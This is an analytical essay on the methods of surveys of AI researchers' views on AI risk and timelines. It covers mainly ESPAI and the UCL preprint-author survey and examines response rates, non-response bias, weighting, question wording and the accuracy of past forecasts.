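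The figures are uncertain because both samples are fairly small. With industry at 30% of non-respondents, the 95% interval around the 61% figure runs from about 48% to 78%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence about women is weaker because they made up only around one in ten of both groups. The respondent sample included about 27 women, and the interval runs from roughly 43% to 101%. The gaps for sector and citations are more believable because Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also drew too many academics and too few people with long publication records.

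The citation gap also supports a prediction by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that such surveys tend to attract junior people who have less email to answer or are keen to have their voices heard. She made it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a 2024 article on the survey's critics. Mitchell received an invitation herself and did not reply, and she says in the article that she generally ignores requests for work from strangers.

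### How far off the results could be

The best-known results concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the assumption that HLMI would exist one day, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, with 58% of respondents giving it at least 5% and 38% giving it at least 10%.

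Without any assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the true share of invited authors who hold a view lies between two limits:

Lowest = r × p

Highest = r × p + (1 − r)

The 38% result is a share of respondents, who were 15% of those surveyed. Among everyone surveyed, the share could be as low as about 6% (0.15 × 38%) if no nonrespondent would have given that answer, or as high as about 91% (6% + 85%) if all of them would have.

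The range of possible true values is as wide as the share of people who didn't answer, so it is wide even when the response rate is good. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post announcing the results, a critic called lilly pointed out that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%. At a 60% response rate, a result of 38% would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from 23% to 63%. A journal that accepts such a survey is also assuming that non-respondents are not wildly different from respondents.

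To reach the bottom of ESPAI's range, every author who held the view would have had to reply, and would have been about ten times as likely to do so as everyone else. It is more useful to work out what milder differences would do. If people with a view were s times as likely to answer as people without it, then

True share = p ÷ (p + s × (1 − p))

| Likelihood of answering, compared with people who gave lower probabilities | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
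|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 48% | 67% |
| Equally likely (as reported) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 29% | 48% |
| 2 times as likely | 23% | 41% |
| 3 times as likely | 17% | 31% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in reply to lilly. He thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large and even a twofold one would be surprising, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest known differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5 times, so a result of 40% could mean a true figure of 30% or 50%. This is an educated guess, since nobody has measured how response rates vary with opinions about risk. It seems sensible, though, because having 15 minutes free probably affects whether someone answers a vague email more than worrying about extinction does.

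If Christiano is roughly right, the result for the 10% threshold is fairly robust. Even a threefold difference would leave about one in six authors giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is more than a tiny fringe.

The result for the 5% threshold is more fragile. If people who would give at least 5% were at least 1.37 times as likely to answer as the rest, their true share of conference authors would be below half, and the true median would be below 5%. The difference in response rates between academia and industry in the example above was larger, at about 1.8 times. Grace and colleagues conclude that a majority of AI researchers saw a non-trivial risk of catastrophe. If non-trivial means at least 5%, "a large share" would be safer than "a majority" for conference authors.

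### What weighting would change

Weighting can correct for groups that replied less often. Grace and colleagues published only the ratio for industry, so this example again assumes that industry researchers were 30% of non-respondents. They would then be 0.61 × 30%, or 18%, of respondents and 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 30%, or 28%, of everyone with a working address. Each industry respondent should therefore count as about 1.5 people and every other respondent as about 0.9.

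If 40% of academics and 30% of industry researchers held some view, the survey result would be 38.2% before weighting and 37.2% after. The ten-point gap between the sectors changes the total by only one point because weighting changes each sector's share by only ten points. If half of the non-respondents worked in industry, the correction would still be only 1.7 points. The actual correction for the extinction questions is probably smaller, since the median answer was the same in both sectors.

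Correcting for region would also change the results only slightly, and in the opposite direction from the one that worries most critics. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave a higher median probability of extinction. AI Impacts argues that a sample with the right share of people from Asia would therefore make AI look nearer and riskier, which seems right. Of the 1,609 people who gave an HLMI forecast and appear in the regional comparison, 39% had studied in Asia. If such people were 84% as likely as average to reply, their proper share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would make the forecast less than a year earlier. This estimate treats people who live in Asia and people who studied there as one group, because the paper gives the response rate only for the former and the forecasts only for the latter.

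The effect of seniority is less clear. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall, so weighting by citations would change very little. But the share declines steadily with time in the field, from 54% of people with at least five years in it to 48% of those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues checked response rates by citations and PhD year, but not by time in the field. If veterans were also less likely to reply, the overall figure is too high, though only slightly, because there are few of them.

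JoshuaBlake, another commenter on the forum post, thought the team should have tried weighting but expected it to have little effect, and these calculations support that expectation. The small corrections show that the characteristics the team could look up have little to do with people's answers, but the sample could still be biased. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply within each sector, region and level of seniority, every one of these weights could be correct and the 38% result could still be 15 points too high.

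### Is 15% a bad response rate?

Critics first object to the 15% response rate. According to lilly, response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about non-response bias, and at 15% nobody can rule it out. AI Impacts replies that 15% is broadly typical, citing a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of preprint authors had a response rate of 4%.

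Other attempts to reach the same population have had no better response rates. Vael Gates, who invited NeurIPS and ICML authors to paid interviews while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recalls that usually fewer than 5% responded. Gates thought those who did were more likely to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money.

These comparisons suggest that the organisers did about as well as anyone could with a mass email, but a bias does not become smaller because other surveys share it. A 15% response rate is compatible with the same range of true figures whether or not it is typical. Gates's description is more reassuring, because sociability and spare time have no obvious connection to views on extinction.

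### Did the topic attract worried researchers?

The second criticism is that people who care about AI risk were more likely to take part. lilly suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. lilly also mentioned a computer science professor, sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, whose colleagues seemed less worried than the results suggested. Christiano had the opposite impression of academic opinion. Both impressions come from a circle of acquaintances, which is a much worse sample than ESPAI's.

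AI Impacts' main answer to concerns about self-selection is that its invitation was vague. This is a strong answer, because few people can select themselves on a topic they don't know about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a question adapted from ESPAI from people at an event at Harvard University. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, since the audience was not made up of conference authors, the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed. Still, if ESPAI had attracted a similarly committed crowd, its median would hardly have been 5%.

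Some recipients could have guessed the topic from the organisers' names, but AI Impacts has some evidence that this mattered little. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Every combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. Similar response rates also don't rule out bias, because a logo could have attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

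AI Impacts also points out that the median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of the group. This makes it unlikely that the group's later fame produced the result. The surveys could still have been biased from the start, for example if people who enjoy speculating about the future are more likely to respond.

### People who saw the questions and left

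A few researchers refused because of the survey's content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that ask people to assume HLMI will exist.

AI Impacts replies that very few people dropped out. In 2023, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. For the question people skipped most often, about when AI could replace AI researchers, 90% answered. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still be 5%.

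This settles the question of drop-outs for the 2023 survey. Only 655 people answered one of the extinction questions because the software randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. Critics commonly misread that number as meaning that everyone else had skipped the question. Drop-outs could still have affected the 2022 survey, which 27% of respondents didn't finish. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and differences in who finished could explain some of the fall.

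People like Dietterich do not count as drop-outs if they leave before answering any questions. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering any. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so AI Impacts thinks many left before reaching it. That is plausible, but the group is large enough to affect the results. If all 492 had stayed and given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 32%.

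There is almost no direct evidence about the much larger group who never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining, but only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands of invitations. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a shift of attention from present risks to long-term ones. Grace suggests that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals, but thinks even that is unlikely.

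She is right that this would have a small effect. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would have given less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to 53% and the 38% to 35%. But 12 volunteers can't establish the 10% figure. People who explain why they refused are unusual, and two out of 12 is statistically compatible with anything from 2% to almost half.

### People who had hardly thought about it

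AI Impacts' best argument uses a question about how much respondents had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", an answer that people who work on AI safety would almost certainly give. Others answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

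The median stays at 5% when everyone who had given the subject at least moderate thought is removed, including activists. This rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that activists created the 5% median. People who can barely remember thinking about a topic are also unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their view of it.

The argument is weaker against other kinds of bias. People who have never thought about superhuman machines may still take speculative questions seriously, and that might make them both more willing to answer and less willing to write 0%. The median can also hide differences between groups, because respondents favour round numbers. JoshuaBlake suspected that many wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". With so many answers at one value, two groups could differ quite a bit in their opinions and still have the same median. There is some sign of a difference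 among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", who gave a median of 9%.

One table in the paper seems to show a far larger difference, with 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% cannot be right, because it would put the first group's median above 10%, and the next table puts it at 5%. The two groups would also account for nearly all of the 38% of all respondents who chose more than 10%, leaving almost nobody who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought.

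In the same table, 41% of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome. If the 41% and the 71% were swapped by mistake, both problems disappear. Until someone recalculates the figures from the survey's public data, the table isn't reliable evidence that concerned people were especially likely to answer the survey, or that thinking about AI makes researchers more afraid of it.

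Enthusiasts may also be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In ESPAI, people who had thought more about the subject gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 15%, while those who had thought less gave 10%. If interested people were more likely to answer, the survey probably overstates how many researchers expect dramatic change, good or bad, and may make HLMI look closer than the average conference author thinks it is.

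### The funders

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from several organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to human survival. Critics suggest that this funding influenced the survey.

Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any one funder. Much of the funding went to respondents, and she says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce it.

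This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the team adjusted the survey to get a particular result. The team also registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published anonymised answers, which makes manipulation harder to hide. But funders can influence research without asking for anything, by supporting people who already share their interests. A group less concerned about extinction might have asked fewer questions about it. A higher response rate would not correct such a bias in the choice of questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. His answers are in the data, so his complaint is not about non-response.

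### What would settle the dispute

Both sides broadly agree that the best test for non-response bias is to survey a smaller sample and offer larger payments. lilly proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 authors and offering each of them $100. If 30% replied, this would cost $120,000, less than the $138,900 that AI Impacts would have owed if every respondent in 2023 had claimed $50. Christiano agreed that this approach would be a good way to measure the bias, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions paying some people much more as a way to improve the survey.

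The test would be useful because it would let researchers compare the answers of people who reply for $50 with those of people who reply only for more. If the two groups gave similar answers, it would be reasonable to expect similar answers from people who never reply. A higher response rate alone would not be enough, because at 30% the range of possible true figures would still be 70 points wide.

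A large payment may not raise the response rate, however. Grace told lilly that the team had tried offering $100 in the 2022 survey and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Some people may think a stranger's offer of a large payment is a scam, and $100 may not persuade well-paid researchers much more than $50 would.

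AI Impacts could also compare early and late respondents in its past surveys. In 2022, reminders raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. If people who answered only after the last reminder were less worried about AI than those who answered at once, people who never answered are probably less worried still.

The two pilot groups from 2023 offer a cleaner comparison because the team assigned people to them at random. Payment should bring in people with little interest in the subject, so if interest in risk had driven participation, the unpaid volunteers would report more concern than the paid respondents. Only answers from before 15 October are usable, because the unpaid group was offered the money after that. Even if each group had 150 respondents by then, the true difference would have to be about 16 points for the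 comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

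## Whether other samples of researchers give different answers

Larger payments might get answers from the rest of the researchers on ESPAI's list, but not from those who were never on it. Other surveys have reached some of these people, but most used different questions, so a different answer may come from the people or from the wording.

### Authors at different conferences

ESPAI contains a small comparison that avoids this problem, because everyone's questions came from the same pool. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts from the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, with forecasts from the four venues they added in 2023. The two groups' forecasts of the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance differed by about three months. Their forecasts for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, differed by 6.3 years. Grace and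 colleagues don't report which group expected either one first. For 35 of the 38 milestones in the comparison, the forecasts differed by less than seven months.

The six-year gap could easily be due to chance. The forecast is for 93 years ahead, and only 774 people answered that question, compared with 1,714 for HLMI.

The paper also describes the comparison in two ways, as original venues against added ones and as NeurIPS and ICML authors against the full sample. NeurIPS and ICML authors made up 58% of the full sample, so the second version would partly compare them with themselves. If the paper used that version, the gap between the original and added venues would be about 2.4 times the reported gap (1 ÷ 0.42), or roughly seven months for HLMI and 15 years for full automation.

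Seven months is still very little, but this is a weak test of whether conference authors resemble other researchers. All six venues are selective, and they draw on many of the same people. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 529 had published in both an original and an added venue, and a paper that NeurIPS rejects in September may well appear at ICLR the next spring. In the formula for coverage bias, B = w × (C − M), M is the figure for the people missed, and the comparison provides no information about it because it only splits the covered group in two. The comparison is also limited to dates, so it doesn't show whether the two groups agree about extinction.

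### The London survey of preprint authors

The University College London survey went much further outside the conferences. From their list of 165,226 preprint authors, O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey:

| Stage | People | Share of invitations |
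|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The last step removed people who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. Counting everyone who started, as the London team did, would raise ESPAI's response rate from 15% to 17.7%. Part of the gap between the two surveys may come from dead email addresses, which ESPAI subtracted from its total and the London team apparently did not. The rest is probably due to the $50 that ESPAI offered.

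The London sample therefore covers a wider population but has a worse non-response problem. It is also geographically skewed. A quarter of respondents worked in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom, but only 8% worked in China, although Chinese institutions accounted for over a quarter of ICLR 2026 papers on a fractional count. This may be partly because the survey was in English and came from a British university. In ESPAI, the median probability of extinction was 10% among people who had studied in Asia, twice the overall figure. If the same is true of preprint authors, a sample with few researchers in China would understate concern about extinction.

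Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 British government survey of the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Researchers and the public mostly agreed about which harms to expect. Given a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, which roughly means a machine with human-level ability across all tasks.

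The team's fuller report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), also says that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. People can be optimistic about a technology and still want to talk mainly about its risks.

The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 126 (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer, so the percentages across all categories add up to about 137%.

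The 3.4% depends on how the coders separated existential risk from related worries. They had other categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer they put under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which another coder might have counted as existential risk. Together with the 3.4%, these categories come to at most 12%, and less if some answers fall into more than one. At 12%, worries about powerful AI would be about as common as worries about malicious use.

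In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports being the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Karanam also notes that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk itself.

### Other samples and their questions

Several other surveys sampled different groups. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed scientists with AI papers in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. The Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts in the United States, and AAAI surveyed its members. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed people who publish at computational linguistics conferences, and Karger and colleagues questioned specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. The Generation Lab, a polling firm, surveyed computer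 science professors in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives newer results from the April and May 2026 wave of LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly make predictions about AI. In November, Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported another survey of AI researchers.

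A dash in the table means that this report gives no figure. Where a survey's date is uncertain, the table gives the date of publication.

| Survey | Sample | Date | Responses | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (ESPAI) | Authors at six venues | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Probability that HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (4.3%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |
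| Michael and colleagues | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 2022 | 327 (5%) | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | 36% agreed |
| Karger and colleagues | Risk specialists and superforecasters | 2022 | 59 domain specialists, 88 superforecasters | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI specialists, 0.38% for superforecasters |
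| Generation Lab | Computer science professors | 2023 | 216 | Feelings about where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| Bao and colleagues | AI scientists in Web of Science | Published 2025 | 2,352 (8%) | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | 41% saw high risks and high benefits |
| Pew | AI experts in the United States | Published 2025 | 1,013 | AI's effects on parts of society, and its regulation | More optimistic than the public, but also wanted more regulation |
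| AAAI | Members | Published 2025 | 475 | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will produce AGI | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Invited panel | April–May 2026 | Over 300 experts on the panel | When AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Median 2030 |
| Survey reported by Sandle | AI researchers | Reported November 2026 | – | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

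The question differs in every row. The 36% of language researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible and the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance may be close only by coincidence. Some people would call a 1% risk plausible, and a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war might not kill everyone.

The survey that Sandle reported seems to show much more support for slowing down than ESPAI did. In 2023, ESPAI asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. Opinion may have changed a great deal in three years. But the results could also differ without any change in opinion, because someone who thinks moderately fast progress would be best overall might still want to slow the few companies at the frontier.

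A gap of three percentage points between populations is even weaker evidence that they disagree, because two surveys of the same conferences can differ by that much. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked almost the same question as ESPAI about the long-run effects of HLMI. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, while ESPAI's was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Most researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, but many also see serious dangers. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Bao and colleagues statistically grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group saw both high risks and high benefits, and another 21% were simply positive. This pattern appears across several samples and question wordings, so it is more trustworthy than any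 single percentage.

LEAP allows a better comparison because all its members answer the same questions. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. In the first three waves, the organisers compared these groups in pairs and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. However, comparisons between groups this small can easily miss moderate disagreements. The organisers chose members for their standing in their fields, and 30 of the 41 professors among the computer scientists work at top-20 institutions. LEAP is therefore better evidence on whether eminent people in different fields agree than on whether conference authors resemble everyone else.

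### Why a 5% median and a 3% share can both be right

The London survey's 3% is the share of respondents who worry about a disaster more than anything else, while ESPAI's 5% is the probability that a typical respondent gives to that disaster. People often compare the two figures even though they measure different things. Karanam's article, for example, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

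Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 5% chance. Three of them worry about it most, and the other 97 worry most about misinformation, which they consider certain to do damage. If both surveys sampled this group, ESPAI's question would correctly give a median of 5%, and the London question would correctly show that 3% worry most about existential risk.

ESPAI's respondents show a similar pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. In another question, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. If the London team had asked these respondents its open question, probably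 few of them would have mentioned existential risk either.

People can believe in a 5% chance of extinction without putting it first, because few people rank their worries by expected deaths, and a distant danger can feel less pressing than one already in the news. One objection is that anyone who truly believed the 5% would put it first, since with 8 billion people alive it means an expected 400 million deaths, far worse than almost any other harm on the list. This objection has some force, because a 5% that only means "small chance, don't know" may have little influence on what people think or do.

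The effects of wording within ESPAI are much larger than the difference between its venues:

| Change within the 2023 ESPAI | Difference in answers |
|---|---|
| Asking for the chance of HLMI by a given year, instead of the year for a given chance | 50% chance in 34 years instead of 17 |
| Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks | 50% chance by 2116 instead of 2047 |
| Asking directly about extinction or disempowerment, instead of using extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome | 41–51% gave at least a 10% chance, instead of 38% |
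| Comparing original with added venues | 50% chance of HLMI about three months apart |

Grace and colleagues find the gap between occupations and tasks surprising, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The two questions also had different introductions, so the choice between "occupations" and "tasks" may not explain the whole 69-year gap.

Answers to the three direct questions about extinction show another inconsistency. The first question was about future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second was about the same outcome through human inability to control AI, and the third was about it happening within the next 100 years. The second describes only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the first. Different people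 answered each question, so the four-point gap may be chance, but careful forecasters should have given the narrower outcome a lower probability.

In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has run the same test on them.

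### What each side says about the other's methods

O'Donovan and colleagues say ESPAI's framing undermines its value. They object that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, asks for probabilities that hide uncertainty and diversity, and comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. Karanam likewise says researchers' views are valuable for what they reveal about perceptions of risk rather than as predictions.

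This criticism is partly fair, because a question about extinction makes people consider a danger they might never have mentioned, and a single median doesn't show how widely opinions vary. But ESPAI also asked about misinformation, inequality, bias and other harms, and let respondents add their own. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers and describe disagreement as one of their main findings. They also say experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", so they claim less for their respondents than the London team suggests.

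O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to the AI Impacts FAQ for the other side of the argument, calling it an interesting response on the methods of both surveys. The London survey is also open to some criticisms when its procedures are compared with ESPAI's. Unlike Grace's team, the London researchers did not pay respondents or report a comparison with non-respondents, although they accept that some self-selection is likely.

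The London team's conclusion from the open question is a more serious problem. O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology instead of a potential superintelligence. The result is good evidence that existential risk is rarely researchers' main worry, but poor evidence that they dismiss it, because the question asked for only one worry. Someone who wrote "misinformation" might have given extinction a 0% chance or a 20% chance.

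### How to separate the sample from the question

A better study would vary the sample and the question separately. It could invite one random group of authors from the major conferences and another of people who had posted AI preprints but had no paper at those conferences. Both groups should get the same invitation in the same month with the same payment. Everyone would answer both ESPAI's extinction question and the London question, in random order:

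| | Extinction question first | Open question first |
|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | Group A | Group B |
| Other preprint authors | Group C | Group D |

Comparing the extinction probabilities from groups A and C would show the effect of the sample, because both groups estimated them before seeing anything else. Comparing the main worries of groups B and D would show the sample's effect on answers to the open question. Comparing A and B would show whether estimating the chance of extinction makes people more likely to name extinction as their main worry.

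The study would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 3% of one group and 6% of another named existential risk. Paying all 3,000 people ESPAI's rate of $50 each would cost $150,000. At the two surveys' response rates, the study would require about 10,000 invitations to conference authors and 35,000 to other preprint authors, which is less than half the number the London team sent.

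An easier first step would be to check which of the London respondents had published at a major conference, if the team can still link answers to names. Everyone in that survey answered the same questions, so comparing conference authors with the rest would isolate the effect of the sample. Neither approach would reach people who don't publish at all, and the two groups could still differ in who chooses to reply.

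Until someone does this, wording seems more likely to explain most of the contrast between ESPAI and the London survey. Changes in wording have moved ESPAI's answers by decades, while the few comparisons that keep the wording fixed found only small differences between groups. But those comparisons involve conference authors or hand-picked experts, so they can't rule out a large difference between conference authors and the rest of the field.

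### How accurate researchers' forecasts have been

A representative sample can still be wrong about the future, because it will reproduce any mistakes the field shares. Enough time has passed to check some of ESPAI's forecasts, and the results are mixed.

In 2023, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They gave the same odds that it could fine-tune an open language model (train it further to improve its performance) without human help. Both are almost certainly possible already, since AI models could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by spring 2026. These forecasts were slightly cautious but reasonable. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

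Their forecasts about mathematics were much worse. They expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a result from the 2024 edition of ESPAI. More than 1,000 conference authors gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026, 28 years before the median date. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

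A median of 2054 doesn't mean that respondents considered 2026 impossible, and even good forecasters can be surprised once. But the median date for HLMI also moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so at least one of those forecasts must be far off.

Conference authors who answered ESPAI after 2016 expected HLMI sooner than those surveyed in 2016, but they gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that the survey first asked about that year. The 2016 group had apparently expected many specific abilities too soon.

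Todd compared 18 months of progress with predictions by several groups and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports better results for forecasts of a single year. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

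| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (median in Epoch AI's analysis) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score at the end of 2025 (median in Epoch AI's analysis) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
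| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than the conclusion that progress was faster than expected. Many of the questions track the same trend in AI capabilities, so one surprise counts several times. Company leaders often made loosely worded claims, which are easier to judge roughly right than precise numbers are. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and giving such questions more weight would improve the cautious groups' scores.

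The order of the groups' forecasts can also change from question to question. In the LEAP wave from April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or they may be more cautious about money and social change than about benchmarks.

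These results also bear indirectly on extinction forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' study, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters gave a low figure because they expected slow AI progress, there is now less reason to trust it. But they may have expected people to keep control of even very capable machines, and maths and programming scores can't show whether that is right.

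## Whether academic and industry researchers differ on catastrophic risk

Industry researchers were less likely than academics to answer ESPAI, but this biases its results on extinction only if the two groups disagree. Surveys have found no clear disagreement between them about catastrophic risk. However, most comparisons include too few industry researchers to rule out a moderate gap, and they provide almost no evidence about the staff of frontier companies.

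### Which people, which employer and which question

A researcher's sector can depend on when a study records it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, worked at Google until May 2023, when he resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A study using affiliations from 2022 papers would probably count him as an industry researcher, while one that asked about current jobs in autumn 2023 would not. Grace and colleagues describe their method of identifying sector only for the sample of respondents they compared with non-respondents.

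Real differences between academia and industry look smaller when people who work in both are counted in each group. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% counted in both groups. Suppose 30% of people who work only in academia hold a view, compared with 50% of those who work only in industry and 40% of those who do both. The gap between the first two groups is 20 points. If 15% of the sample counts in both groups, the survey would show 32% for academia and 46% for industry, a gap of only 14 points.

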